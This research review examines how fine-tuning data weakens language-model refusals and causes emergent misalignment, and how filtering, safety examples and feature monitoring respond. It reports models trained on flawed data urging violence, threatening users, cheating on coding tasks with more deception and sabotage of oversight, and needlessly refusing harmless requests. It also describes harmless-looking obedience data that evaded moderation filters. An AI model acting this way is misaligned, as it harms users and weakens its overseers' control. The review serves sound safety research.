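Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data contains no harmful examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of everyday instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further.

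The size of this effect depends on the model, the data and the training set-up. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that training on chat summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate from 1.5% to 23.4% but hardly changed Gemma's (from 1.8% to 2.0%). Yang and colleagues trained the same Llama-2 model on the same kind of summaries and measured only 0.9%. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on maths problems weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did.

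There is no agreed explanation. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists three earlier ones: a small group of unusual examples that conflict with safety training, overly aggressive training settings, and the geometry of the loss around the safety-trained model. It proposes that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that directs harmful requests towards a refusal, which would also explain why developers can often restore refusals afterwards. Qi, Panda and colleagues point again to the opening tokens. Penalizing changes to the first five tokens of a response cut Llama-2's rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning on the chat summaries from 23.4% to 3.2%, with almost no loss of quality on the task.

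*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by He and colleagues in which 100 harmless examples raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%. These examples were chosen because their effect on the model resembled that of harmful ones, and most were lists, bullet points and maths questions. In comparison, 100 randomly chosen examples raised the success rate to 13%.

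A filter that looks only for harmful content will miss some examples that weaken refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues wrote ten conversations that contained nothing harmful but taught the model to present itself as completely obedient. After ten training passes over these conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 87.3% of harmful requests, up from 0%. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged any of the ten, including a GPT-4 judge that had flagged all 100 openly harmful examples in the earlier experiment. Alignment data could accidentally contain a similar flaw, such as a set of answers that praise following instructions without mentioning any limits.

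Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, which limits what a filter for harmful content can achieve. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, Mistral answered 11.7% of harmful questions before fine-tuning, 17.9% after training on clean chat summaries, and 41.3% when those summaries included the 392 examples that GPT-4o had missed. A perfect filter would have lowered the last rate by 23 percentage points, but the model would still have answered more harmful questions than it did before fine-tuning. To measure the damage from residual flaws, developers need to compare their model with one trained on clean data rather than with the original model.

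The refusal rate doesn't measure all of the damage either. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on Dolly, that refused relatively often but in one answer threatened to kill the user for voting. The original model had produced nothing like it.

### Safety examples as a counterweight

Mixing a small share of refusals into the training data prevents much of this damage. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, mostly refusals, to 20,000 ordinary instructions and used the mixture to train models that had no previous safety training. Harmful answers began to decline with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially, with no clear loss of general ability.

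Refusals also work against harmful examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues added safety examples to their 100 harmful ones and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mixture:

| Safety examples added | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8 |
| 10 | 72.1 |
| 50 | 26.4 |
| 100 | 23.0 |

Even an equal number of safety examples left the rate far above the original 1.8%. Safety examples also protect less as the harmful share of the data grows. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, adding them cut Llama-2's harmful score from 72.7 to 26.8 when 5% of the data was harmful, but only from 82.0 to 62.2 when half of it was.

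Synthetic alignment data usually contains many good answers to difficult requests, whereas film reviews and database queries contain none. One hundred harmful answers among thousands of good ones should therefore do less damage than the same hundred did in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. This is an inference, since none of these experiments planted harmful answers in a large alignment dataset. The inference is weaker when the flaws are concentrated in one topic. If a judge misses answers that comply with harmful requests only on privacy, for example, refusals about weapons may do little to protect the model's behaviour on privacy.

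Adding more refusals also makes the model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds. When Bianchi and colleagues trained a model with 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the data, it showed this exaggerated caution on more than half of 50 safe test questions. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) likewise found that each further batch of safety examples brought a smaller gain in safety and more needless refusals.

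The proportion of general data matters as well as the number of refusals. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), on a small Portuguese-language model, increased the number of harmful requests behind its refusal examples from 50 to 465 without adding general examples. The share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and needless refusals nearly doubled. Restoring the proportion fixed most of the problem.

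Harmless examples help most when they resemble the requests that the model wrongly refuses. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), 248 harmless requests built from the innocent parts of harmful ones reduced needless refusals more than about 22,000 general instructions did. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a model only on difficult harmful prompts, and it then refused 74% to 84% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Mixing in an equal number of such harmless prompts lowered the range to 30% to 51%, but successful jailbreaks rose from 2.1% to 5.1% in one version and from 3.1% to 7.9% in another.

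Safety examples can also be flawed. *DataRx* (2026) mixed examples from two safety datasets into a set of maths problems. A few examples from one dataset, Aegis, made the models much safer. Examples from the other, BeaverTails, made the models less safe as their proportion rose. The researchers attribute this to noisy or low-quality samples. A developer who adds refusals to make up for an imperfect filter therefore needs to check them at least as carefully as the rest of the data.

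## How wrong answers in one field lead to general misalignment, and at what share

Training a model on answers that comply with harmful requests weakens its refusals, which does damage when someone asks for something harmful. Training on wrong advice alone can cause emergent misalignment, which also shows up in answers to harmless questions. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with code that had security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

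A refusal test can miss general misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but its results on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, did not change much.

Wrong answers in fields other than code can also cause general misalignment. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers from any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on the correct answers did not. When a user said they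 needed money fast, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting money.

Wang and colleagues asked each model 44 questions. A grader model counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. This rule was stricter than the original study's, and the researchers checked a sample of the worst answers by hand.

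### The persona explanation

A model fine-tuned on wrong answers about car maintenance can start recommending unrelated harms, such as robbing a bank. Wang and colleagues propose that this happens because the model learned during pretraining to imitate many kinds of people, including cruel and reckless ones, from text by and about them. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the cruel and reckless personas because they make those answers more likely.

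Suppose, as an invented example, that a model answers as a careful assistant 99.9% of the time and as a reckless character 0.1% of the time. The careful assistant recommends a double dose of blood thinner once in 10,000 answers and the reckless character once in ten, so the overall chance of this advice is about 1 in 5,000. If fine-tuning raises the reckless character's share to 10%, the chance rises fiftyfold, to about 1 in 100. The same change makes every other wrong answer in the dataset more likely, so training pushes the model strongly towards it. But the reckless character also has views on crime and power, and the model becomes more likely to express those too.

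Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that each respond to a particular kind of text. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning on wrong answers, then strengthened the top 1,000 one at a time. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters and to role-play jailbreaks. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers altered the feature directly and saw the behaviour change.

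o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, also became misaligned when the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so this result suggests that the model already had a general tendency toward misalignment before this training. In its reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

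*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. On prompts outside its field, the medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. The study also took 50 pairs of answers from the medical model's output, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer, and measured how fine-tuning had changed each model's preference between them. Fine-tuning moved the preference towards the misaligned answer in all 50 pairs for the medical and financial models and in 49 for the sports model, by similar amounts. Three models with different training data had therefore learned to favour much the same bad answers, as the persona explanation predicts.

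A rival explanation is that fine-tuning erodes earlier alignment training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that models with better alignment at the start lost more of it when they learned to write insecure code (a correlation of −0.60). But Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so erosion of safety training can't fully explain the effect. Fine-tuning could still both weaken the assistant character and strengthen a malicious one, since the two changes would have similar effects on behaviour.

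If the persona explanation is right, wrong answers about medicine, tax and car repair all strengthen the same character, so their effects add up instead of cancelling out like random labelling errors. This is an inference from the explanation, and it applies only to errors that a bad character would be more likely to make than a careful one, so it would apply little to typing errors or vague answers.

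### How much wrong advice it takes

Most experiments on emergent misalignment use training data that is entirely wrong. Wang and colleagues also mixed wrong answers with correct ones from the same field, keeping the total at 6,000 examples. With subtly wrong health advice, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers once 25% of the examples were wrong. With insecure code, misalignment appeared only at 75% and was mild.

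The researchers suspect that code data caused less misalignment partly because of how they generated it, and partly because the code-trained models often answered questions with more code, which doesn't count as misaligned. The effect also varies between examples within a single field. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5% of a set of bad examples produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while another 5% produced only 20%.

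The model's internal activations changed at a much lower share of wrong data than its behaviour did. When only 5% of the data was wrong (300 examples), the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active for both code and health advice, but the misalignment score was still zero.

An informal series of experiments found a similar gap in two much smaller models, versions of Llama with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Bad medical advice made up 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the training data, and good medical advice made up the rest. The experiments measured internal drift by comparing each model's activity with that of a model trained only on good advice, using the same prompts.

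| Bad advice in the data | Internal drift, as a share of the drift at 100% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 100% | 100% |

AI judges flagged a meaningful share of answers only in models trained entirely on bad advice, or on at least 50% bad advice when the questions were chosen to expose the problem. This suggests that drift did not rise in proportion to the dose, since 10% bad advice would then have caused 10% of the drift that 100% did. The runs were exploratory, used little computing power, and measured overall drift rather than a particular persona. Some of the drift may just be the model learning to give bad medical advice.

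A model can change a lot internally and still behave normally, because the chance of a rare answer may rise many times over and still be small. Suppose, as an invented example, that the log-odds of a misaligned answer (the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is its probability) rise in proportion to the drift, from −12 before fine-tuning to −1 after training on bad data alone. The fully trained model would give misaligned answers 27% of the time, but the chance would be only about 1 in 7,500 at 28% of the drift and about 1 in 1,150 at 45%. A test with a few hundred answers would probably find none in either case. The measured rate would stay flat and then jump, although the model changed gradually inside.

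### Internal features as an early warning

Wang and colleagues propose monitoring features such as the toxic persona feature to detect misalignment before ordinary tests do. Among the models they examined, the change in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned from the aligned, and a single prompt was enough to do so. The feature also rose in a model they trained to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

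The researchers acknowledge that these conditions were favourable. They knew which misbehaviour they were looking for and had questions that reliably provoked it. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so the persona was likely to be among the largest changes in the model. Full alignment training is longer and more varied, and changes many features at once.

The researchers tried the first step without the misalignment questions, ranking features only by their activity on the training data. The toxic persona feature and three features related to sarcasm still ranked among the top 100 of 2.1 million. A person could examine a hundred features by hand, but they didn't test whether anyone could tell which ones mattered without knowing the misbehaviour in advance.

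It is also unclear how to respond to an alarm when only a small share of the data is wrong. Monitoring this feature would have flagged the model trained with 5% wrong data, which passed every behavioural question. The warning could be a false alarm or the only visible sign of a real problem. As with refusals, the model should be compared with one trained on clean data, because any fine-tuning changes some features.

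### A second series with contradictory conclusions

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested more shares of wrong answers (10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%), also with GPT-4o and 6,000 examples per run. They trained models on finance, health, law and code, with separate series for obvious and subtle errors in every field except code, where they used only obvious ones. This made 35 training jobs. They then asked each model general questions from earlier research on emergent misalignment, and an AI judge rated how "evil" the answers were.

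The paper contradicts itself about its main result. Its results section says that 10–25% wrong data has insignificant effects on performance and moral alignment, but its discussion says that dangerous and misaligned outputs rose by an order of magnitude at the same shares. The abstract says that performance fell dramatically but moral alignment did not. Because of these contradictions, the paper's tables are a better guide than its prose. Two of the three authors also work at Invisible Technologies, a company that supplies training data, and the paper stresses the need for very careful data curation. However, it also advises against unnecessary fine-tuning, which would not help the company sell data.

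The table shows the percentage of answers rated evil. It omits the published health figures because they are identical to the finance figures in every cell, almost certainly due to a copying error.

| Wrong answers in the data | Finance, obvious | Finance, subtle | Law, obvious | Law, subtle | Code, obvious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 25% or 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 9.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
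| 90% | 22.5 | 38.9 | 29.7 | 46.5 | 0 |

No model gave an answer rated evil until more than half of its data was wrong, and the code models never gave one. These results support the claim that small shares of wrong data have no visible effect on general behaviour. The threshold here is also much higher than the 25% Wang and colleagues found for health.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. The percentages fit a test of only about 40 answers per model, since 2.3%, for example, is one answer in 43 or 44. A model that gives evil answers 7% of the time would still give none in 40 answers about once in twenty tries. Ouyang and colleagues also ran the models at a temperature of zero, so each model always picked its most likely next word. A model with a 5% chance of recommending a crime might therefore never do so in the test, but would do so regularly in normal use.

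The same setting probably explains the results within each field. When 25% of the finance, health or law data contained obvious errors, at most one of about a hundred answers was dangerous. At 50%, six to ten were. The models didn't reproduce the share of errors in their data, because the correct answer was usually still the most likely one. Error rates could be considerably higher under ordinary settings, which allow less likely answers.

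The base model still did better in one respect, giving 89 excellent answers to 100 finance questions, compared with 16 after fine-tuning on data with 10% obvious errors. Some or all of this drop may have come from the style of the other 90% of the data rather than from the errors. Ouyang and colleagues didn't train a model on entirely correct data, so their results can't separate the two effects.

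### Replications on open models

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code. They measured emergent misalignment as the difference between a model trained on insecure code and the same model trained on secure code. A judge scored the models' completions of 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code and described a gun and a killing after training on insecure code.

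Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both training runs, and three others did in one. Since all of the training examples were insecure, most of these models have no threshold share of insecure examples at which they become misaligned, at least with this kind of data and this amount of training.

By contrast, all 12 models became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that health advice does more damage than code. But part of the difference may come from the test, since several of its categories concern people's safety and welfare, which reckless medical advice affects directly. On TruthfulQA, a separate test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, seven of the 12 got worse.

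In both experiments, larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation between size and susceptibility of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. The code did not consistently misalign any model below 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the two results don't conflict. If size increases susceptibility, experiments on small open models may underestimate the risk to the large models leading companies train.

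The newest models might be less vulnerable. The two most recent releases in the study by Domingues and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least, and Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed at all. The researchers think its unusual architecture may be responsible, because their fine-tuning method left much of the model untouched. They also trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

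The threshold for misalignment depends on how hard a developer trains on the data as well as on what the data contains. Schreiber and Goldstein tested models repeatedly as they learned to write insecure code, and on average the models had reached 93% of their final skill before misalignment appeared. A much lower learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment in GPT-4o while keeping almost all of the coding skill. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining. That conclusion doesn't hold for medical advice, where misalignment appeared at only 39% of final skill and no model could reach 90% without becoming misaligned.

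### How the test changes the measured rate

A dose-response curve depends on every part of the procedure used to measure misalignment. In most studies, an AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence (whether it makes sense as a reply). An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

The measured misalignment rate depends heavily on the questions asked. The first study chose its eight best-known questions after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the study's misalignment rate was 20% on these questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

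The measured misalignment rate also depends on the judge and the scoring rules. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules for scores exactly on the cut-off, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also point out that the usual judge instructions include the phrase "I am worried it might be harmful for humans", which could bias the judge towards finding harm.

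The choice of judge and cut-off matters less when comparing results within a single study. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied the cut-off widely for four models and three training tasks. The rates changed, but the difference between the rates before and after fine-tuning followed the same pattern.

Low rates of misalignment are especially hard to interpret, because harmless data can also produce them. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 harmless conversations about unpopular tastes in art and music, and separately on 200 harmless factual answers about manure, stool samples and similar subjects. Of the models' coherent answers, 5.9% and 4.5% were misaligned. Another team had found a similar rate, 4.0%, after training on insecure code. If a model trained on a mixture with some wrong advice scores 5%, the unusual style or subject of the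 data could account for the whole result. A study can rule this out only by including a model trained on similar data without the errors.

Differences in answer length can also mislead researchers. Rao and colleagues trained their model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. It appeared to recover after only 40 good examples and to resist the second round of bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again.

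A single rate also doesn't show which behaviours have changed. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user, with 3,202 test items. They excluded items from the field of the training data and compared most datasets with a harmless version built from the same prompts. Their measure of change runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). Averaged over eight models, training on insecure code gave a score of zero on the eight popular questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Training on a flawed maths dataset also gave a score of zero on those questions but shifted deception by 0.31. The original models already gave deceptive answers to 46–70% of the deception items, so that shift is a rise of very roughly 9 to 17 percentage points.

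Scores on the popular questions track the overall size of the change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 across 104 combinations of model and dataset. But scores near zero are less reliable, and those are the ones that matter for judging how much flawed data is safe.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable or less coherent, which a judge may mistake for misalignment. Coherence fell in every model that Domingues and colleagues tested, by up to 26.5 percentage points. The usual method discards incoherent answers, so the misalignment rate covers only the remaining answers, which may not be typical. Ministral-3-14B, the most susceptible model, also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

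### What a threshold of 25% means

GPT-4o gave misaligned answers on a strict test of 44 questions when 25% of the health advice in its training data was subtly wrong, but gave none at 5%. Misalignment may therefore begin anywhere between those shares, and a more sensitive test might detect it earlier. The 25% figure comes from one model, one dataset size and one kind of error. Wang and colleagues warn that it isn't a lower bound, because other research has changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of deliberately corrupted data.

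The figure therefore does not show that leaving 20% of a dataset flawed is safe. It doesn't reflect the persona feature, which was already more active at 5%. Because every dataset contained 6,000 examples, it can't separate the effect of the share of flawed examples from the effect of their number. A general test can also miss misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained on a mixture of bad and good data could pass the standard questions and still misbehave on prompts that resembled the bad data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that adding unrelated chat data reduced misalignment without eliminating it.

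The threshold also applies only to general misalignment. A model can give dangerous advice about blood thinners without ever recommending a bank robbery. Refusals can fail with far smaller amounts of bad data, as in the experiments of Yang and colleagues.

Accidental flaws in alignment data are probably less likely to cause broad misalignment than these wrong answers, which GPT-4o was told to write. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real human-written data, they saw broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned before fine-tuning or was slightly incoherent afterward. A few percent of varied factual mistakes therefore seems unlikely to make a model malicious.

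We can be less confident about subtly wrong values. An answer that treats the people who enforce a safety rule as obstacles is closer to what a malicious character would say than a wrong answer about car maintenance is. But most alignment data shows an assistant behaving well in difficult situations, which should strengthen the good character more than correct health advice does. None of these dose-response experiments mixed answers with subtly wrong values into otherwise good alignment data, so the relative size of the two effects is unknown.

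## Why some flawed examples do more damage than others

Flawed examples of the same kind do different amounts of harm, which a dose-response curve doesn't show. Removing a fifth of the answers from a set of bad career advice can make a model trained on the rest better or worse, depending on which answers are removed. To find out which examples matter, researchers use training-data attribution, which estimates how much each example pushed a model towards a particular behaviour.

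### How attribution works

Training on an example changes the model's weights (its internal numbers) in a direction that makes the example's text more likely. Researchers can compute this direction from the example's gradient without completing a training run. They can also use answers in which a model has already shown an unwanted behaviour to compute the direction that would make that behaviour more likely. If the two directions are similar, training on the example makes the behaviour more likely.

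In a hypothetical model with only two weights, raising the first weight makes misaligned answers more likely. An example that moves the weights by (+3, +1) has a similarity score of 0.95 with the direction that raises only the first weight, where 1 means the same direction. An example that moves them by (+1, +3) scores 0.32, and one that moves them by (−1, +3) scores −0.32, so it makes misaligned answers slightly less likely.

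A fuller version, the influence function, estimates the effect of giving example m a little more weight in training as

−∇φ · H⁻¹∇ℓₘ

Here φ measures the behaviour, ℓₘ is the loss on example m, ∇ is the gradient, and H describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction around the trained model. H is too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it or leave it out.

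Researchers then rank the examples by score, remove some from the top or bottom, train a new model on the rest, and compare its behaviour with that of a model trained with the same number of examples removed at random. This retraining tests the scores, which are only estimates.

### Removing bad advice can make a model worse

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* applied this method to OLMo 3 7B, an open model fine-tuned on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice from Wang and colleagues' datasets. The model answered 44 general questions ten times each, and a judge model rated about 45% of the answers misaligned. The researchers then removed 20% of the advice, selected in several ways, and retrained the model 12 times for each way with different random seeds and data orders. For comparison, they ranked the advice with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers.

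| Advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful, according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| 20% least harmful, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Removing the least influential fifth of the examples made the model about ten points worse, even though every removed example was bad advice. The milder examples probably dilute the effect of the worse ones. Among the published examples, one of the most influential tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses, post randomly on social media and hope for the best. One of the least influential tells a business analyst who wants to move into sales to read about negotiation, watch films about selling and practise pitches on friends, which is thin but mostly sensible advice.

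Flawed examples vary gradually in how much damage they do. The researchers sorted the advice into ten equal groups by influence and trained a model on each. The least influential group produced a misalignment rate about 20 points lower than a random tenth did, and the most influential group about 20 points higher. The groups in between mostly followed the ranking. Part of the effect is that the model learns some bad advice less well. After training on only the least influential 20%, it gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on everything.

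*Concept Influence* (2026) also found that examples from the same flawed dataset differ in how strongly they misalign a model. It used 50% mixtures based on four kinds of flawed data, including insecure code, bad medical advice and mistaken maths.

It is still unclear what makes an example influential. In the career-advice study, a model rated each answer for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the user's vulnerability. Wrong and overconfident answers tended to be more influential, but the correlation was moderate, and selecting examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence.

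### Models agree only partly

The researchers repeated the experiment on ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All ten became misaligned, and in each, removing the most influential fifth left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth.

The most damaging examples differed from model to model. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the rankings from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad car advice, and it was negative for some pairs on career and education advice. Rankings weren't noticeably more similar within a model family than across families. Scores from another model still helped to filter OLMo's data, but usually less than OLMo's own. A developer therefore can't rely on one list of the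 most damaging examples for every model.

### Filtering an ordinary dataset

The career advice was wrong by design, whereas Reddy and colleagues applied attribution to Tulu 3, a widely used public set of 939,343 fine-tuning examples with no planted flaws. They used a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) to compute the gradient of each example and compared it with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe answers from a separate safety dataset. They removed the 20% of Tulu 3 whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe answers and trained four models on the rest.

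The table shows the percentage of the time that the model complied with a harmful request when an attack added an optimised string of characters to it. For comparison, the researchers also removed 20% at random and, separately, the 20% that a judge model rated least safe.

| Model | All data | Random removal | Judge's removal | Gradient-based removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
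| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

Removing the examples the judge flagged hardly helped the three small models, which suggests that little of the data that weakened them looked unsafe. Against a harder attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, gradient-based removal lowered the success rate by only three to seven points.

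Removing too much data made the attack succeed more often. For Llama 3.2 1B, gradient-based removal worked best at 20%, and at 40% the attack succeeded slightly more often than with no filtering (39.0%). The judge's removal worked best at 10%, where the attack succeeded 35.0% of the time, and at 20% and 40% it was worse than no filtering. Reddy and colleagues think that past these points the filters were removing examples that support safety. Gradient-based removal already removed some such examples at 20%, when it took out 39% of the WildJailbreak subset, including plain refusals of harmful requests.

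The removed examples also included a disproportionate number of simple coding tasks and transcripts in which a tool had failed. Reddy and colleagues stress that these patterns are only suggestive. They tested only one reference set of unsafe answers and measured general safety, so their results don't show whether the method would find other kinds of flawed examples, such as those that teach flattery.

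The same team tested whether gradients can pick out the examples that cause emergent misalignment. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how similar their gradients were to those of harmful answers from a model trained on the insecure code. After that training, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, where chance is 50%. Before the training, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%. The scores therefore separated the two kinds of code little or not at all until the damage had happened, so for this kind of flaw, attribution is better at explaining a bad result than at preventing one.

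### Correct refusals that teach the wrong lesson

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied a safety dataset of 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 helpful answers to harmless ones. They wrote a simple formula that predicts from 75 internal features whether Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct will refuse, then measured how one training step on each example would change the formula. One example was a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog. It strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as intended, but also made refusal less likely for questions about copyright permission. Another example, a refusal to answer a sexual question, mainly taught the model to refuse harmless general enquiries.

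The researchers flagged examples whose main effect fell on unrelated features, then retrained the model without them. In one version they removed flagged examples automatically, and in another only after a person had reviewed them. A judge model then assessed the answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

| Training data | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
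| None (original model) | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 |
| Flagged examples removed automatically | 96 | 36 |
| Flagged examples removed after review | 96 | 28 |

Removing examples after review prevented ten needless refusals but also one warranted refusal. However, the researchers trained each version only once and didn't test removing the same number of examples at random for comparison. Removal also changed the balance between refusals and helpful answers, which could itself reduce needless refusals. The prompts used to choose examples overlapped with the test prompts, and the formula predicted refusals correctly only 64–70% of the time. The study is stronger evidence that correct examples can have side effects than that this method can reliably find such examples.

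### Subtle and obvious errors

Subtle errors are more likely than obvious ones to survive filtering because they are harder to catch. Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds using the same questions and found that subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment. Their obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while their subtle errors contained more technical detail.

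Ouyang and colleagues found that subtle errors did more damage than obvious ones when 90% of the data was wrong, but that their effect faded faster as the share of correct answers rose. At 75% wrong data, subtle errors produced fewer "evil" answers than obvious ones in finance and law. The evidence for this reversal is weak because it is based on only one or two answers in each field.

The career-advice study seems to contradict both, since its most influential examples tended to be clearly wrong. But its least influential examples contained mild errors rather than subtle ones. Recommending a beginners' course to an experienced engineer wastes the engineer's time, whereas a plausible but wrong dose of blood thinner could kill a patient. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that being harder to notice doesn't make an error less damaging.

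The damage done by examples a filter misses depends on whether they are mildly harmful or subtly wrong. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the harmful examples that GPT-4o missed did less damage than random ones, so many of them were probably mild. But GPT-4o was filtering for harmful requests. A judge that checks whether advice fits a constitution may mostly miss subtle errors, and none of these studies tested that case.

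### Similar tasks and room for a harmful answer

The effect of a flawed example also depends on what users later ask the model to do. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) to make 12 datasets, each with good and bad answers to the same prompts. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on the bad answers from one dataset at a time, then tested it on all 12.

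Misalignment spread easily from one subject to another but less easily between tasks. Bad tutoring in one subject made the model a bad tutor in the others, while bad critiques had much less effect on its tutoring. Advice and tutoring strongly affected each other, possibly because the model can tell the user directly what to do in both. These results fit *Conditional misalignment*, in which misbehaviour appeared when prompts resembled the flawed training data.

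Askin and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a small model trained from scratch on artificial sequences, where they could set exactly how similar the subjects and tasks were. Misalignment also spread further from tasks the model had learned well. But "misaligned" here only meant choosing the second of two equally valid answers, so the experiment tested how habits spread, not harmful behavior.

Some prompts also leave more room than others for answers that are both harmful and coherent. Bad advice about a risky investment can sound reasonable, but most bad summaries of a passage of mathematics would be nonsense. A judge model rated the potential for harmful but coherent answers as low, medium or high from the prompt alone. After fine-tuning on bad data, models tended to give more misaligned answers to prompts with higher ratings.

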